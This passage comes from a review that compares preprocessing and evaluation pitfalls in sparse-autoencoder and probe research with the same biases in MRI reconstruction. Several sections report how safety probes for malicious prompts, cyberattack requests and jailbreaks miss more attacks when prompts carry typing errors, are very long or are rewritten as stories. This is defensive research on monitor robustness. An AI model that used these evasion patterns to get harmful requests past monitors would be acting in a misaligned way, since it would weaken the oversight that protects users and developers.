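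Delisle and Tan also tested a preparation they call a bypass, which removes the dominant direction from the activation before it enters the autoencoder, then adds it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. Because the final output includes the dominant direction, the bypass does not make the test easier by leaving out part of the task.

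The practical benefits were mixed. When the researchers used the features to classify text in four tasks, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They also tried to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" by altering a few features. The success rate rose from zero to 37.5 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Autoencoders trained on filtered activations

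*Qwen-Scope* shows both outcomes of the 100-token calculation in practice. Because the cutoff was unknown, Delisle and Tan tried removing activations larger than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Each cutoff removed about 0.8 per cent of the activations in the early and middle layers they tested. This raised the recovered variance from −2 to 76 per cent for one autoencoder in layer 7, but lowered it from 77 to 67 per cent for one in layer 18.

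In layer 30, the score also depended on the cutoff. One autoencoder's score fell from 93 to 72 per cent with a cutoff of 5 times the median, but stayed at 93 per cent with a cutoff of 20 times the median because the filter removed nothing. A reader who knows only that the developers filtered large activations cannot tell which score to expect.

Delisle and Tan also compared autoencoders trained on all activations with autoencoders trained only on those up to ten times the median size. They tested both on all tokens and on ordinary tokens, whose activations are below the cutoff. The table gives the percentage of variance left unexplained (lower is better), averaged over three training runs.

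| Model | Trained on all, tested on all | Trained on filtered, tested on all | Trained on all, tested on ordinary | Trained on filtered, tested on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 353% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 31.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% | 644% | 17.4% | 17.2% |

On ordinary tokens, the two kinds of autoencoder performed nearly the same, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, where filtering the training data made the results somewhat worse. On all tokens, the autoencoders trained on filtered data failed badly. In GPT-2, their errors were three and a half times as large as the variance they were meant to reproduce.

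These errors also worsened the language model's predictions. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-2's loss was 4.11 with the autoencoder trained on all activations and 5.32 with the one trained on filtered activations. With the second autoencoder, the model typically assigned the correct next token less than a third of the probability it assigned with the first.

The filter can reverse a ranking. Delisle and Tan compared four methods in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and in both models the filtered autoencoder had the lowest error on ordinary tokens but by far the highest on all tokens. MoDL and compressed sensing similarly swapped ranks when Shimron and colleagues changed the processing of MRI images.

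A user can avoid much of the damage by passing very large activations through unchanged and applying the autoencoder only to the rest. The experiment shows the risk of using the autoencoder on activations it wasn't trained on, but filtering may still be a good way to study ordinary tokens.

### Scores that miss what the network learned

Even with consistent preparation, a good score may be weak evidence that the features are meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing about how to process language.

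In an automatic test, a language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge where the feature was active. The trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, had overlapping scores. The shares of variance recovered were also similar in many settings. A control that received random noise instead of consistent word vectors scored close to chance on the description test.

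One likely reason is that many features in the random models responded to a single word. Such features are easy to describe but give no information about what the network has learned. When Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words, the trained models did differ from the random ones, especially in later layers. They claim only that these average scores can fail to show anything extra that autoencoders find in trained models. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small.

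Errors of the same size can also differ in their effects. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in a language model with autoencoder reconstructions, then with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions harmed the model more, and in GPT-2 they changed its predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did.

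Gurnee's result first suggested that autoencoders make unusually harmful errors. But Engels and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in later studies that used another kind of random error as the baseline. Purely random errors may be unusually harmless because they point in directions that have little effect on the model. Either way, two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect the model quite differently.

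Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task. They compared probes built on autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce training data and mislabelled examples. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

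The choice of text can also create a false explanation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an earlier language model from Google. They found that a neuron could seem to represent one simple idea, judging by its strongest responses in one dataset, but the pattern did not hold in others. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in common datasets and recommended using several datasets. A label that fits a feature on cleaned text may therefore not fit it on ordinary text.

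### Probes on ordinary prompts and real traffic

Probes have a more direct practical use, so researchers have tested how they respond to messier inputs. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. They then made an average of 3.3 small changes to each test prompt, such as mistyping a letter or replacing a question mark with a full stop.

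At a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe missed 2.6 per cent of malicious prompts without typing errors and 14.6 per cent with them. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The typing errors were a stress test and were not matched to errors measured in a sample of users. Still, people often make errors like these, whereas the worst-case perturbations in MRI came from a computer search.

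Besides using clean text, the original test drew on the same datasets as the training data, which also helped the probes. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left entirely out of training, the AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design, even before they added typing errors. A probe that seems almost perfect may have partly learned features specific to its training datasets.

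The detection rate can fall while the AUC barely changes, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change adds 2 points to every prompt's score, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now exceed the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers updated a language model without retraining its probe, false-alarm rates shifted while the AUC changed little. Estimating the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, but a check based on ranking missed most of them.

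In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7 per cent of short attack prompts and 99.1 per cent of long ones. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about one part in 9,000 of the average. Yet the probe's overall weighted error was 6.2 per cent, because Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

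Changing the probe's design helped a great deal. The selected version scored each text by its highest-scoring short stretch and missed 3.0 per cent of the long attacks, but it still missed 42.5 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Training on long prompts also worked. One design missed 87.9 per cent of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3 per cent when its training included long ones.

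The researchers used real traffic only to measure false alarms. They removed personal information, trained on prompts from one Google service and tested on coding prompts from another. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of the coding prompts. The attack prompts came from experts or were generated automatically, so the study does not measure how many real users' attacks the probe would miss.

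Evidence on whether autoencoders help probes handle new data is mixed. Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap, which suggests that their original training text was part of the problem.

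By contrast, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that, in a project with Rakuten, autoencoder probes generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes did. The project used the probes to detect personal information in users' messages, which is a different task, so both results may be right. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method.

Preprocessing activations can make a probe more robust. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by comparing them with a fixed set of reference examples. For probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, the AUC was 75.3 per cent with this step and 63.0 per cent without it. The method was less dependable for probes moved from curated prompts to real conversations, which lay further from the reference examples.

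Some differences between testing and use hardly matter. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the numerical precision of the calculations and the number of prompts processed together. Across 1,392 comparisons on activations from prompts, probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

### How closely this resembles the MRI problem

The table sets each part of the MRI bias beside the evidence from interpretability.

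| Part | MRI | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked processing | Scanners pad images and databases may compress them | Papers usually disclose it, though *Qwen-Scope*'s cutoff is unclear |
| Target that shares the processing | The reference is the processed image | The target is often the cleaned activation |
| Score that conceals an error | Measured for padding and compression | Measured for autoencoders, including on raw activations |
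| Worse results on raw data | Measured for networks trained on padded or compressed images | Measured for autoencoders trained on filtered activations |

The claim that a probe trained on cleaned activations would do worse on raw ones is mostly an inference. The experiments with typing errors and long prompts change the text itself, so they measure distribution shift and not the effect of undoing a preparation step. They make the drop plausible but do not measure it.

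The whole comparison is also an inference from separate lines of research. Delisle and Tan compared ways of training and scoring autoencoders, while Shimron and colleagues studied image reconstruction. Similar arithmetic can mislead researchers in both fields, but their errors may not be equally common or harmful.

MRI and interpretability researchers differ most in what they can check. MRI researchers have a known forward model and a complete, though noisy, scan as a reference. Interpretability researchers can measure precisely how well an autoencoder reproduces a vector, because the software records every activation exactly. But they usually have no independent list of the concepts the model uses and no known equation linking those concepts to the activations, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right features.

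Preprocessing also does no harm if the user can repeat it and the paper reports it. A user can subtract a fixed average, normalise a vector or skip the first token on a new prompt. If a company's probe always takes normalised activations as input, a test on normalised activations is the right one. Shimron and colleagues' term "data crime" would not apply, because the probe is tested on the same kind of data it receives in use.

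A user who asks a new question generally does not know the right answer, so they cannot select prompts by whether the model answered correctly. They also cannot balance harmful and harmless prompts, because that requires the labels the probe is supposed to predict. These steps can be useful in a laboratory study, but the resulting score does not measure performance in ordinary use.

### An experiment that would test the comparison directly

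To test the effect of a preparation step directly, a researcher would record raw activations on varied text and apply the step to a copy. They would then train and tune the same method separately on each version and test each trained result on both versions, which gives four scores. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The four GPT-2 scores make it possible to tell a harder test from unsuitable training, which was difficult when networks moved from padded to unpadded MRI data. The autoencoder trained on all activations left only 0.4 per cent of the variance unexplained on the raw test, so the test was not too hard for this kind of autoencoder. The one trained on filtered activations failed because its training had not prepared it for the largest values.

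Delisle and Tan have therefore done most of this experiment for one cleaning step, one type of autoencoder and four language models. A fuller version would test other common steps, such as dropping the first token or rescaling each vector. It would convert all reconstructions back to the original units before scoring them, because an error measured after rescaling may have a different size in the model. It would also report ordinary and very large activations separately, so that a few tokens could not determine the result.

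For probes, the raw version should include prompts that the model answers wrongly, ordinary typing errors and a realistic proportion of harmful requests. The tester would set each probe's threshold before seeing the final test data, then report missed attacks and false alarms as well as the AUC. David and colleagues have tried part of this. Training on text with typing errors reduced the loss in detection from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Reading the activations a few tokens after the end of the user's message reduced it to 0.6, without any cleaning of the text.
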